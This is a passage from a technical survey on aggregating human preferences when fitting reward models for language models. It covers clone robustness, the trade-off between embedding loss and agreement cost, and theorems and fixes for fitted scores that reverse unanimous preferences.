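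In the earlier example, 60% of respondents rank three answers a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. With one copy of each answer, b has a Borda score of 63.3% and a has 56.7%. If three paraphrases of a are added, and respondents consider them equivalent to a, the score of b falls to 51.7%, because most of its opponents are now versions of a, which beats it. The score of a falls only to 53.3%, so a takes the lead even though no respondent's preferences have changed. The copies help the majority's choice here, but extra copies of c would help b.

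Halpern and colleagues explain why this matters more for language models than for elections. A language model tends to produce a few substantively different answers to a prompt, each in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered the answers. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find.

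Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would mean for a fitting procedure to be immune. The procedure is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of options and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new option x′ within ε of an existing option x has two effects:

- x and x′ get scores that differ by at most δ
- the score of every existing option changes by at most δ.

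The definition assumes enough data that the recorded vote shares equal the true shares. With small samples, votes on a clone may improve the estimates for the original, so a change in the scores can be desirable.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit, with the usual penalty on large scores, is not robust in this sense. Moving the clone closer to the original doesn't help, because even a perfect copy adds another opponent to every average. Maximal lotteries, which choose among options by their majority margins, are somewhat more robust. Exact copies do not affect them, but Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate clones can, however close they are to the original.

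### Giving less weight to crowded answers

Procaccia and colleagues repair the fit by giving each option x a weight w(x). This is the share of the space of all possible options that lies closer to x than to any other option in the data. The new loss is

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²

where P(x,y) is the share of people who prefer x to y, and the last term is the penalty on large scores. The fitted scores then rank options by a weighted Borda score, in which an opponent from a crowded region counts for less. If the four versions of a in the example share the weight that a had alone, b leads again by 63.3% to 56.7%.

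In an example from the paper, options are points in a square with sides of length 1. The data contain three corners, and then somebody adds a near-duplicate of the corner (1,1).

| Option | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| (1,0) | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| (1,1) | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| (0.9,1) | – | 39.5% |

Together, the original and its clone have 42% of the weight, up from 37.5% for the original alone, and this increase vanishes as the clone moves closer to the original. The clone has about 16 times as much influence on the fit as the original because it lies nearer to the empty middle of the square. This imbalance is harmless as long as people regard the two options as equivalent.

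Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each respondent's scores for any two options differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those options. They also show that the weighted loss equals the loss on a data set of every possible option if people judged each unseen option exactly as they judged the nearest one in the data. The method therefore borrows judgments from nearby options, the same kind of borrowing that went wrong with walking to BART.

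Procaccia and colleagues ran a test with the single prompt "Describe Paris", using the language model GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to play the respondents. The three types of respondent valued food, art and romance differently. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, the topic with the highest average score under the standard fit changed from romance to art. Under the weighted fit, the averages for all three topics hardly moved. The researchers present this as one case in which near-duplicates cause trouble and don't draw conclusions about how common such cases are. Ordinary answers to this prompt might not separate so neatly into topics.

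The guarantee depends on the chosen distance. Halpern and colleagues write that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but have to specify when two answers count as close. That can be just as hard. "Take two tablets a day" and "take twenty tablets a day" differ by one word, and an embedding may well place them close together. The weighted fit would then treat them as near-clones, although respondents regard them as completely different. It could also treat an English answer and its French translation as distinct, if the embedding places them far apart.

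The weights also depend on how the space of possible options is defined. Suppose options lie on a line from 0 to 1, with nine answers between 0 and 0.1 and a tenth at 1. The tenth answer gets at least 45% of the weight. A developer may want this if the tenth is a valuable minority answer, but it may also be gibberish. The space of embeddings has vast regions that correspond to no sensible text, and an odd answer at the edge of such a region gets the weight for all of it. In the Paris test, Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube as the space and found similar results with other spaces.

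### Information lost and disagreement exposed

Coarser features would also neutralize duplicates, because two paraphrases with identical features count as one option in the score. But coarser features could also merge answers that people have real preferences between. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates this loss from the harm done by disagreement.

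Let P(y,z) again be the share of people who prefer y to z. Let Q(y,z) be the average of these shares over all pairs of options that have the same features as y and z. The excess loss of a score measures how much worse it predicts votes than a model that knows P for every pair. Dong and colleagues prove that, for any score computed from the features,

excess loss = average of D(P, Q) + average of D(Q, σ(r(y) − r(z)))

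where D(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the penalty for predicting q when the true share is p.

The first average is the embedding loss, the information lost when different options have the same features. The second is the agreement cost, the part of the remaining voting pattern that the score does not fit. If all options have the same features, Q is 50% everywhere and the agreement cost can be zero, but the embedding loss is large. If no two options have the same features, the embedding loss is zero and all the excess loss is agreement cost.

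The example has three answers, A with features (1,0), B with (0,1) and C with (1,1). Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

Suppose the score uses only the first feature. A and C then look the same, so the model must predict a 50% split between them, although 67% of people prefer C. Against B, A gets 67% of the vote and C gets 33%, so the model predicts the average, 50%, for both. With this feature alone, people seem to have no preferences among the three options, and there is no conflict to resolve.

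With both features, the model can score the three answers separately, but no set of scores can fit the majority preferences among them, which form the same cycle as in the first section. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it again predicts 50% for every pair.

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
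| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

(The averages cover all nine ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself.)

The second feature doesn't make the predictions better or worse, but it changes what a developer can learn from the error. With both features, the developer can see that no single score could do better and that the remaining choice is how to treat the disagreement, for example by using a pairwise model, whereas with only one, the developer might think better features would help.

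### Do richer features make a score worse?

Dong and colleagues argue that they can, and that the best number of features depends on the data. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · C

Here e is the average squared difference between P and Q. C is how often three randomly drawn options, as described by the features, form a majority cycle, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided vote. C includes only cycles in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least δ, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The theorem covers scores whose predictions are no more lopsided than the shares Q.

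Adding features to an existing description can never increase e. It also never lowers a minimum that Dong and colleagues derive for C, and may raise it, so adding features can reduce one part of the bound while increasing the other.

These are only lower bounds, and the loss itself may behave differently. In the three-answer example, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.037 with one feature and 0.012 with both (for δ = 1/6), but the actual loss is 0.038 in both cases. Adding features can expose a conflict, but it cannot raise the lowest achievable excess loss, because the score does not have to depend on them.

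They can even remove a conflict that coarse features created. Suppose everyone ranks nine answers in the same order, numbered from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best, and a coarse description sorts them into three groups:

- group X contains answers 2, 4 and 9
- group Y contains answers 1, 6 and 8
- group Z contains answers 3, 5 and 7.

An answer from X beats an answer from Y in five of the nine possible pairings, Y beats Z in five of nine, and Z beats X in five of nine. With this description, a population that agrees about everything appears to have a majority cycle. The cycle disappears when the description distinguishes all nine answers. A high agreement cost may therefore result from features that group answers badly rather than from disagreement between people.

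Dong and colleagues tested their account on three sets of real preferences: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They turned the jokes, sushi names and chatbot responses into embeddings with two pretrained language encoders. They grouped items with the same features, fitted one score per group and repeated this with more and more dimensions. On all three data sets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as dimensions were added, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

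The two parts moved in opposite directions, which fits the theory. The rise in the total needs another explanation, at least if each description contained the previous one, because the best possible fit could not then have become worse. For example, the optimization may have stopped too early. Some experiments used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers kept the language model fixed in those experiments, so its implied scores could not adapt to the finer groups. The curves are therefore weak evidence that a developer should limit the number of features for the sake of agreement.

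Developers often train the embedding and the score together, but this does not necessarily produce a good description of the options. Dong and colleagues studied a loop that fits both to the current answers and then makes high-scoring answers more common in the next round. They prove that neither the information lost through merging nor the frequency of cycles has to shrink from one round to the next. The loop can stop changing only when all the remaining answers have the same score. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss grew. But the loop is more extreme than ordinary training because it has no penalty for moving away from the original language model.

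### Features that a new option shares with old ones

A stronger reason to keep descriptions simple is that detailed ones can make it impossible to score unseen options. Neither the embedding loss nor the agreement cost measures this problem. A method that fits one score per group, as in these experiments, can score a new option only if it falls into a group that contains old ones. If the features are so fine that every option has its own group, the embedding loss is zero, but the method can't score any new options.

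As more features are used, more groups are left empty. Twenty yes-or-no features define 1,048,576 groups. Even 240,000 comparisons between pairs of answers cover at most 480,000 answers, which leaves more than half of the groups empty. Some features in a learned embedding may also record traits such as length or style, which can mislead a reward model when a new answer combines them differently.

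A weighted sum of the same 20 features has only 20 weights to fit. It can score every group, including the empty ones, because it assumes that the features' effects add up. In the earlier example of a chatbot that both praises its users and takes their side, that assumption alone produced the prediction of 82%.

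## How a fitted score can reverse a unanimous preference

A weighted sum scores every option with the same few weights, so adjusting them to correct one option's score also changes the scores of others. Fitting the weights therefore involves trade-offs between comparisons, and Ge and colleagues proved that the fitted scores may get a comparison wrong even when all respondents agree on it.

### What the theorem covers

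Their model is generous to the fit. Every respondent ranks every option in the data without error, and each ranking follows from a weighted sum of the same features that the shared score uses. The fit chooses the shared weights that minimize

Σ n(a,b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), summed over all ordered pairs of options

where n(a,b) is the number of respondents who prefer a to b. The loss ℓ(t) is the penalty when the rejected option scores t points more than the preferred one. For the Bradley-Terry model, ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)).

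The theorem applies to every non-negative loss that meets two conditions:

- The loss is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as t grows. It must also either never decrease or be strictly convex.
- The loss is lower than ℓ(0) for some t. Otherwise, giving every option the same score would be optimal.

For every such loss, there are options and respondents for which the fitted score violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem covers the hinge and exponential losses as well as Bradley-Terry. The respondents give complete and correct rankings, so neither noise nor missing data can explain the failure.

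Majority consistency applies only if some weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking. Ge and colleagues give an example where none can. Three respondents each care mainly about a different feature. Six specialist options each have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and an all-rounder has 1/4 on every feature. Every respondent ranks the all-rounder second, behind their own favourite specialist, so it beats each specialist by at least two votes to one. But a weighted sum gives the all-rounder at most three quarters of the largest weight (ignoring signs), while one of the specialists scores that whole weight. No weighted sum can put the all-rounder first, so majority consistency does not require it.

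### Free scores respect unanimity

The result depends on the features. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proved that fits do respect unanimity when each option has its own freely adjustable score.

Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but the fit gives a the lower score. Anyone who prefers b to some third option x also prefers a to x, so a wins at least as large a share of the votes as b against every other option. Swapping the two scores would give the higher score to the option with the better record, which would make the observed votes more probable. The original scores therefore can't have been the best fit. This argument requires that a and b were compared with the same options equally often, which is seldom true of real data.

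A weighted sum usually rules out this exchange, because any weights that swap the scores of a and b would also change the scores of other options.

Majority consistency fails even with free scores, as in the earlier 60/40 example, where a common third option lifted b above the majority's choice. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew random vote shares for three options with a majority ranking, the Bradley-Terry fit departed from that ranking in 16.6% of cases. Requiring the scores to be a weighted sum makes unanimity fail too.

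### A worked example

Suppose answers have two features, detail and clarity, and respondents compare three answers, A = (2,1), B = (1,1) and C = (0,0). Two thirds of respondents have weights (1,1), so they like both features and rank the answers A, B, C. The other third have weights (−1,0), so they dislike detail, don't care about clarity, and rank the answers C, B, A.

Let the shared weights be w₁ and w₂. The score of A exceeds that of B by w₁, and the score of B exceeds that of C by w₁ + w₂. Two thirds of respondents prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, and the best fit makes these two gaps equal. That is possible only if w₂ = 0. As the section on pooled fits explained, the fit also has to match the average share of the vote for A, which gives

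σ(w₁) + σ(2w₁) = 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3

where σ is the logistic function. The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.47. The model predicts 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C, where the true share is 67% each time.

The fitted order of the three old answers matches the majority's, and it reverses no unanimous preference because the respondents don't all agree on any pair. But the shared weights are (0.47, 0), so clarity doesn't affect the score, although two thirds of respondents value it and nobody dislikes it. These weights are not a non-negative combination of the respondents' weights, so the shared score must reverse some unanimous preference. For example, everyone would prefer an unseen answer with one unit less detail and three units more clarity than C, because it scores 2 higher for the first group and 1 higher for the second. Its shared score is 0.47 lower than C's, so the model predicts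 that 39% would prefer it.

Ge and colleagues add a slightly displaced copy of each answer so that the reversal appears in the data. The table uses their construction with a displacement of e = 0.01, which gives fitted weights of about (0.45, 0.03).

| Answer | Features | Rank for two thirds | Rank for one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.94 |
| A′ | (2 − e, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.93 |
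| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.49 |
| B′ | (1 − e, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.48 |
| C′ | (−e, 3e) | 5 | 1 | −0.0035 |
| C | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Every respondent prefers C′ to C, and the data include all of these preferences, but the fitted score ranks C′ last. The fit also violates majority consistency, because the weights (1,1) would exactly reproduce the ranking that two thirds of respondents share, but the fitted score does not.

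The published proof needs a small correction. It places the copy of C at (−e, δe) with δ between 0 and 1. A respondent with weights (1,1) would then prefer C to the copy, because the copy loses e from lower detail and gains less than e from higher clarity. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect set of weights and that the theorem holds once it is corrected. With δ = 1/2, for example, the first group could have weights (1,3) instead of (1,1). This gives the ranking the proof requires, and the fit depends only on rankings. Another fix, used in the table, is to keep the weights and move the copy by setting δ = 3.

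*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* takes the second route, with δ = 2, and simulates the example with a 60/40 split and some noise in the answers. The violations became more frequent as the amount of data grew. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry fit violated both axioms in all 30 runs.

### Disagreement limits the weights

If the respondents agreed on every pair, the reversal could not happen. Multiplying weights that order every pair correctly by a large number brings the loss on each pair close to zero, while a wrongly ordered pair always has a loss of at least log 2. The scaled weights would therefore have a lower total loss than any weights that order a pair wrongly.

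Disagreement prevents the weights from growing. On a pair that splits two to one, the average loss at a score difference of t is

(2/3) · log(1 + exp(−t)) + (1/3) · log(1 + exp(t))

which is lowest at t ≈ 0.69 and rises on both sides. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a finite budget for the size of the weights. Comparisons that occur often, or between options whose features differ a lot, can add more to the loss when the score gets them wrong. They therefore have more influence on how the fit spends the budget.

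In the table, A and C are about 70 times as far apart as C and C′. Ranking C′ level with C would require weights of about (0.40, 0.13). Those weights would lower the loss on that pair by about 0.002 but raise the total loss on the other 14 pairs by about 0.004, so the fit leaves the pair in the wrong order. If the copies lie further from the originals, the unanimous pair has more influence on the fit. The reversal still occurs at e = 0.03 but not at e = 0.04.

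In this small data set, the fitted score can reverse only slight preferences, because the two groups of respondents barely distinguish C′ from C. Among unseen options, it can also reverse larger ones. The fitted weights (0.45, 0.03) reverse the preference in every pair that differs in the same direction as C and C′, however far apart the two options are. For example, an answer with one unit less detail than C and three units more clarity scores 0.35 below C, and its predicted support against C is 41% instead of 100%.

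A limit on the weights can cause a reversal even with a single respondent. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example that works when a respondent has weights (0.1, 1) and ranks the options (1,0), (−0.01, 0.01) and (0,0) in that order. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best ones are very close to (1,0). They reverse the last two options and almost ignore the second feature, which matters ten times as much to this respondent as the first. This happens because the options differ greatly only in the first feature, so putting weight there reduces the loss most. The usual penalty on large weights can have the same effect.

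### Reversals in real data

Nasipuri and colleagues counted the reversals in rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments. They used 500 questions, each with four AI-written statements ranked by five people, and represented each statement and its question together as an embedding of 768 numbers. A linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

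These reversals are among pairs included in the fit, so they measure how badly it reproduced known votes. The features alone can't explain most of them, because Nasipuri and colleagues found other weights for the same embedding that reversed far fewer pairs of both kinds. This is also a harder test than the theorem's, because real respondents need not have linear preferences.

Nasipuri and colleagues also show when a weighted sum is flexible enough to avoid the problem. If there are at most one more options than features, and the options don't line up in some special way, a weighted sum can give them any scores at all. With 768 features, this holds for up to 769 options, but the experiment had 2,000. A score could therefore show no reversals in a test on a few hundred texts and still produce them on a larger set.

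### Polynomials and neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible score, a polynomial of any fixed degree, can still violate both axioms. The simplest case of their proof has a straight-line score, four options and three respondents. Two respondents care only about the first feature, with weights (1,0), and the third cares only about the second, with weights (0,1), so nobody objects to more of either feature.

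| Option | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| P′ | e | e |
| Q | 1.52 | −2.04 |
| R | 1.88 | −2.75 |

For a very small e, the Bradley-Terry fit gives weights close to (−1, −1). Every respondent prefers P′ to P, but the score ranks P′ lower. An unseen option with one more unit of each feature than P would be better for all three respondents, but the model predicts that only 12% would choose it over P.

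The reversal happens because the features are correlated. From P to Q to R, the first feature rises and the second falls by more, so their total falls. Two of the three respondents prefer the option with more of the first feature, which always has the lower total. A score that rewards a low total therefore reproduces the votes as well as any scores could, and the one comparison that reveals the mistake is too small to change the fit. The same problem can arise in reward models if, say, the more informative answers in the data are nearly always the less polite ones.

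For a polynomial of degree D, the proof uses D(D+1) + 2 options, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The options lie on parallel lines, placed so that only one polynomial of degree D gives them their ideal scores. This polynomial again rewards a low total. The loss must be strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, as the Bradley-Terry loss is.

A second theorem concerns neural networks with one hidden layer. With two features, such a network computes

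r(x) = β + Σ αᵢ · max(0, aᵢx₁ + bᵢx₂ + ηᵢ)

where the number of terms in the sum is the network's width. For any fixed width of at least 2, there is a bound W such that the best network with all its parameters between −W and W can violate unanimity. This theorem makes no statement about majority consistency. Its proof needs enough options to pin down the network's behaviour around the copied pair, 27 for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10.

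In both theorems, the model's size is fixed before the options that make it fail are chosen. For any given list of options, a large enough network could assign any score to each one, and the exchange argument for free scores would then show that unanimous preferences are preserved on that list. The argument would not cover pairs that include an unseen option, because the data would not determine that option's score.

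Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks with any fixed number of layers and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models and most reward models. Their theorems assume that the features stay fixed, but developers often let them change during training. The results are therefore a reason to check large reward models for reversals, but they don't show how common reversals are in those models.

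### Principles as voters

Unanimity among many people is rare, which makes the theorem look less important. If each person independently picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, five people all pick it in 59% of cases and fifty people in 0.5%. The rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report suggest that about a quarter of the majority preferences in their five-person groups were unanimous. In a pool of thousands, there might be hardly any unanimous preferences. Majority consistency has a similar weakness, because it does not apply when the majorities form a cycle.

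The reversal can also happen without unanimity. Suppose 1% of the respondents in the worked example have weights (1,0), so they like detail and don't care about clarity, while the other two groups keep their relative proportions. These respondents prefer C to C′, but the other 99% still prefer C′. A score fitted to A, B and C still gives clarity no weight, so it ranks C above C′. An axiom that applies only to unanimous pairs does not cover this case, which is almost as serious.

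Hollender and Kraiczy respond by treating written principles, rather than people, as the voters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model can compare answers using a list of principles. Asking the model which of two answers is more helpful, which is more honest and which is more harmless takes little compute. With only three voters, unanimous verdicts should be common, and few developers would want to reward an answer that is worse on all three principles.

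The worked example needs only two such voters, helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose detail makes an answer both more helpful and more dangerous, while clarity only makes it more helpful. The weights on detail and clarity are then (1,1) for helpfulness and (−1,0) for harmlessness. If there are two helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, the fitted score ranks C′ below C, although C′ is both more helpful and more harmless.

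Linearity is also easier to defend for principles than for people. Research on language models has found that some broad concepts correspond roughly to directions in an embedding (the linear representation hypothesis). A principle like harmlessness might be such a concept, but a person's overall taste in answers probably combines many concepts.

This makes the theorem relevant to developers who train on written principles, but unanimity now means that one answer is better than another by every principle on the list. People may still reject that answer for a reason the list omits, such as a breach of someone's privacy. Adding a privacy principle would help, but it would also reduce the number of unanimous pairs.

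Developers also decide how many comparisons to collect under each principle, and in the example this decision determines whether the reversal occurs. If more than half the comparisons come from helpfulness, the fitted weight on detail is positive and C′ ranks below C, provided the copies are close enough to the originals. If more than half come from harmlessness, the weight is negative and C′ ranks above C, as it does under both principles.

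## Changing the rule, the model or the data to prevent reversals

To rule out such reversals, a developer can replace the fit with a different aggregation rule, let scores deviate from a weighted sum, or change which comparisons go into the fit. Researchers have proved that all three approaches can preserve unanimous preferences. The proofs for the first two cover only the options that respondents compared. The proof for the third also covers unseen options, but under conditions that real data sets don't meet.

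### Why majority verdicts are not enough

Many developers already replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting a score. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency for almost any loss that never decreases. Each pair then has only one verdict, as in the earlier case of respondents who agree on everything, so scaling up weights that reproduce all the verdicts gives a lower loss than any weights that get a pair wrong.

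Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity still fails for every linear rule that depends only on majority verdicts, whatever loss or procedure it uses. Their proof resembles the earlier all-rounder example but uses four features. Eight specialists each have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the all-rounder has 1/5 on every feature. Again, any weights put some specialist above the all-rounder.

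Suppose five respondents each rank one positive specialist first, the all-rounder second and the negative specialists last. The table shows four possible sets of votes.

| First choices for | Votes 1 | Votes 2 | Votes 3 | Votes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Specialist 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Specialist 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ge and colleagues fill in the lower ranks so that all four sets of votes produce the same majority result for every pair. A rule that depends only on those results must return the same ranking for all four sets. If it ranks specialist 1 above the all-rounder, it reverses a unanimous preference in the first set, where nobody ranks specialist 1 first. The same happens with specialist 2 in the second set, and so on. Ranking a negative specialist above the all-rounder would reverse a unanimous preference in all four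 sets.

If each option can have its own free score, the majority's verdicts lead to the Copeland rule, which respects unanimity. As with the Bradley-Terry fit, violations of unanimity come from requiring each score to be a weighted sum. A linear rule therefore needs more information about the votes than the majority's verdicts, at minimum a list of the unanimous pairs.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

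Ge and colleagues use such a list in a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

1. Count how many other options each option beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. List all pairs on which the respondents agree unanimously. From now on, consider only weights that respect every pair on the list.
3. Go through the options from the highest Copeland score to the lowest, and give first place to the first option that some of these weights rank first.
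4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the last place.

Each test is a linear program that checks whether any weights θ satisfy θ·(a − b) ≥ 1 whenever a has to rank above b, either because everyone prefers a or because the places already filled in the ranking require it.

For example, suppose three respondents give three features the weights (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). They all like every feature, but each cares mainly about a different one. They rank three specialists, an all-rounder R and an option Z that has none of the features.

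| Option | Features | Rank for respondents 1, 2, 3 | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (¼, ¼, ¼) | 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
| S₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 3, 3 | 3 |
| S₂ | (0, 1, 0) | 3, 1, 4 | 2 |
| S₃ | (0, 0, 1) | 4, 4, 1 | 1 |
| Z | (0, 0, 0) | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

Everyone ranks Z last, so all the weights must be positive. R has the highest Copeland score, but its weighted sum is only a quarter of the total weight, while the best specialist's is at least a third. R therefore fails the test for first place, and S₁ passes it. The final ranking is S₁, R, S₂, S₃, Z. This doesn't violate majority consistency, because no weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking, which puts R first.

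The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also puts an option first if most respondents do, and an option never loses first place by moving up in someone's ranking. But the rule isn't consistent across groups, because if two groups of respondents each produce the same ranking, pooling their votes may produce a different one. Ge and colleagues also examine a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the weights that contradict the fewest individual votes. That rule is consistent across groups but violates unanimity, and it loses its consistency if unanimity is added as a constraint.

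Leximax Copeland assumes that every respondent ranks options by a weighted sum of their features. Each respondent's own weights then agree with every comparison on which respondents are unanimous, so the rule always has at least one set of weights to choose from. Without the assumption, it may return nothing, for example when options differ in a single feature and everyone prefers a middling value. Nasipuri and colleagues object that developers cannot test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

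The rule needs only the majority verdicts and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples, which seems much safer for majorities than for unanimity. If 1% of people disagree with everyone else, a random sample of 20 will be unanimous 82% of the time. But in a large sample, a single misclick removes a pair from the list of unanimous pairs.

### One ranking, many possible weights

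The rule determines the order of the listed options, but many different weights produce that order. The table compares two sets of weights that both give the ranking S₁, R, S₂, S₃, Z but place an unseen option N, with features (0.85, 1, 1), differently.

| Option | Score with weights (1, 0.2, 0.1) | Score with weights (1, 0.02, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| S₂ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
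| S₃ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| N (unseen) | 1.15 | 0.88 |

All three respondents would prefer N to S₁. The second set of weights ranks S₁ above N, although it agrees with every unanimous preference among the five listed options.

Leaving Z out has a more drastic effect. The respondents don't agree unanimously on any pair of the other four options, and the majority ranks them R, S₁, S₂, S₃. The weights (−1, −1.1, −1.2) produce this ranking, so the rule has to return it. All three weights must be negative, because R comes first only if a quarter of their sum exceeds the largest weight. The score therefore penalizes all three features, although the respondents like them. It would rank an unseen option with more of every feature below one with less.

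Every rule that satisfies majority consistency on these four options has the same result, so this is an argument against the axiom as well as against Leximax Copeland. It also suggests keeping obviously bad answers in the data as a simple precaution, because they can show which features people like even though nobody disagrees about them. Here, one option that everybody considered bad was enough to keep the weights positive.

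### A correction for each listed option

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the axioms and give up the requirement that scores be a pure weighted sum. Option a gets the score θ·a + s(a), where s(a) is its own correction. Their linear program finds the smallest corrections that make the score respect the votes:

minimize Σ |s(a)|, summed over all listed options

subject to θ·(a − b) + s(a) − s(b) ≥ η for every enforced pair, and every weight between −1 and 1

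The margin η is a small positive number, 0.00001 in most of the experiments. The weights need limits because otherwise one could sometimes meet any margin by multiplying them by a large number.

The enforced pairs are the majority's preferences, except where these form cycles. To break cycles, the method ranks the options by how many majority votes they lose, fewest first, and drops every majority preference that contradicts this ranking. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to every option that beats a, so b loses more votes than a.

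This program has a solution for any set of rankings, even if respondents' preferences are not linear. The corrected scores satisfy unanimity and majority consistency, and they put the Condorcet winner first if there is one. The total correction also measures how far the votes are from fitting a weighted sum, but a correction can be necessary merely because η is too large for the differences between the features. No weighted sum can respect all the enforced pairs if and only if some combination of the enforced differences a − b, with non-negative multipliers that are not all zero, adds up to zero. For instance, if people prefer an option with a value of 1 to options with values of 0 and 2, the differences are 1 and −1, which add up to zero.

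### What remains for a new option

The guarantee holds for the corrected scores. An unseen option has no correction, so its score is θ·x alone. The weights that need the smallest corrections may be poor for scoring unseen options.

Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one respondent and four options, described by a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The respondent ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With a margin of 1, the smallest total correction is 3.03, at a weight of about −0.016. Without the corrections, this weight reverses four of the six pairs. A positive weight would reverse only two but require a total correction of more than 4.

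The second version of the program therefore also charges the weighted sum for its own mistakes. It minimizes

Σ |s(a)| + λ · Σ max(0, η − θ·(a − b))

where the second sum runs over the enforced pairs. Each term is the amount by which the weighted sum, without corrections, falls short of the margin. The parameter λ is the price of a shortfall. At λ = 0 this is the original program. Raising λ reduces the total shortfall at the cost of larger corrections, up to a limit. In the example, λ = 30 gives a positive weight of about 0.016 and a total correction of 4.95. The number of reversed pairs usually falls too, but not always, because the program charges for the size of mistakes instead of counting them. An exact count would require yes-or-no variables, which make the problem much harder to solve.

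On the Habermas Machine data, the uncorrected weights from this version reversed 1.39% of the enforced pairs, compared with 17.51% for the linear Bradley-Terry fit. However, both figures again come from pairs included in the fit. Each question has four statements, which give three independent differences, so the 768 weights have 1,500 differences to match in total. With that many weights, a score can reproduce many votes without capturing what people liked about the statements. The Bradley-Terry fit may also have been at a disadvantage, because its weights had to stay between −1 and 1 and the optimizer stopped after at most 100 steps.

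The advantage shrank when the researchers compressed the embeddings to fewer features:

| Features | All enforced pairs reversed: program | Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: program | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

With 150 to 500 features, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the program designed to prevent such reversals. One likely reason is that the program treats a unanimous pair the same as a pair that splits three to two, while the Bradley-Terry fit counts every vote. If the method breaks cycles by counting defeats, its weights depend only on which option the majority prefers in each pair. The impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues then applies, so the weights must sometimes reverse a unanimous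 preference even among the listed options. Penalizing shortfalls on unanimous pairs more heavily would be a simple improvement.

### Comparisons in every direction

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fit and the weighted sum but change the comparisons. If respondents have linear preferences, the length of the difference between two options does not affect which one a respondent prefers, but it does affect the loss. If every respondent gets the same comparisons, and those comparisons have equal length and cover all directions equally, the fitted weights satisfy unanimity over the whole feature space, including for options that nobody compared.

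The theorem requires at least two respondents whose weights point in different directions. It holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and any other loss that is convex, never decreases, has a lower bound and rises at zero. Because the data are symmetric, for fitted weights θ of a given length, a respondent's part of the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that respondent's weights. A smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose θ reverses a direction x that everyone prefers. Turning θ towards x by a suitable amount, without changing its length, then reduces its angle to every respondent's weights. This lowers everyone's part of the loss, so θ was not the best fit.

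For the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted weights have the same direction as the average of the respondents' weights, with each respondent's weights first scaled to length 1. This average is a non-negative combination of the respondents' weights, so the fit respects unanimity.

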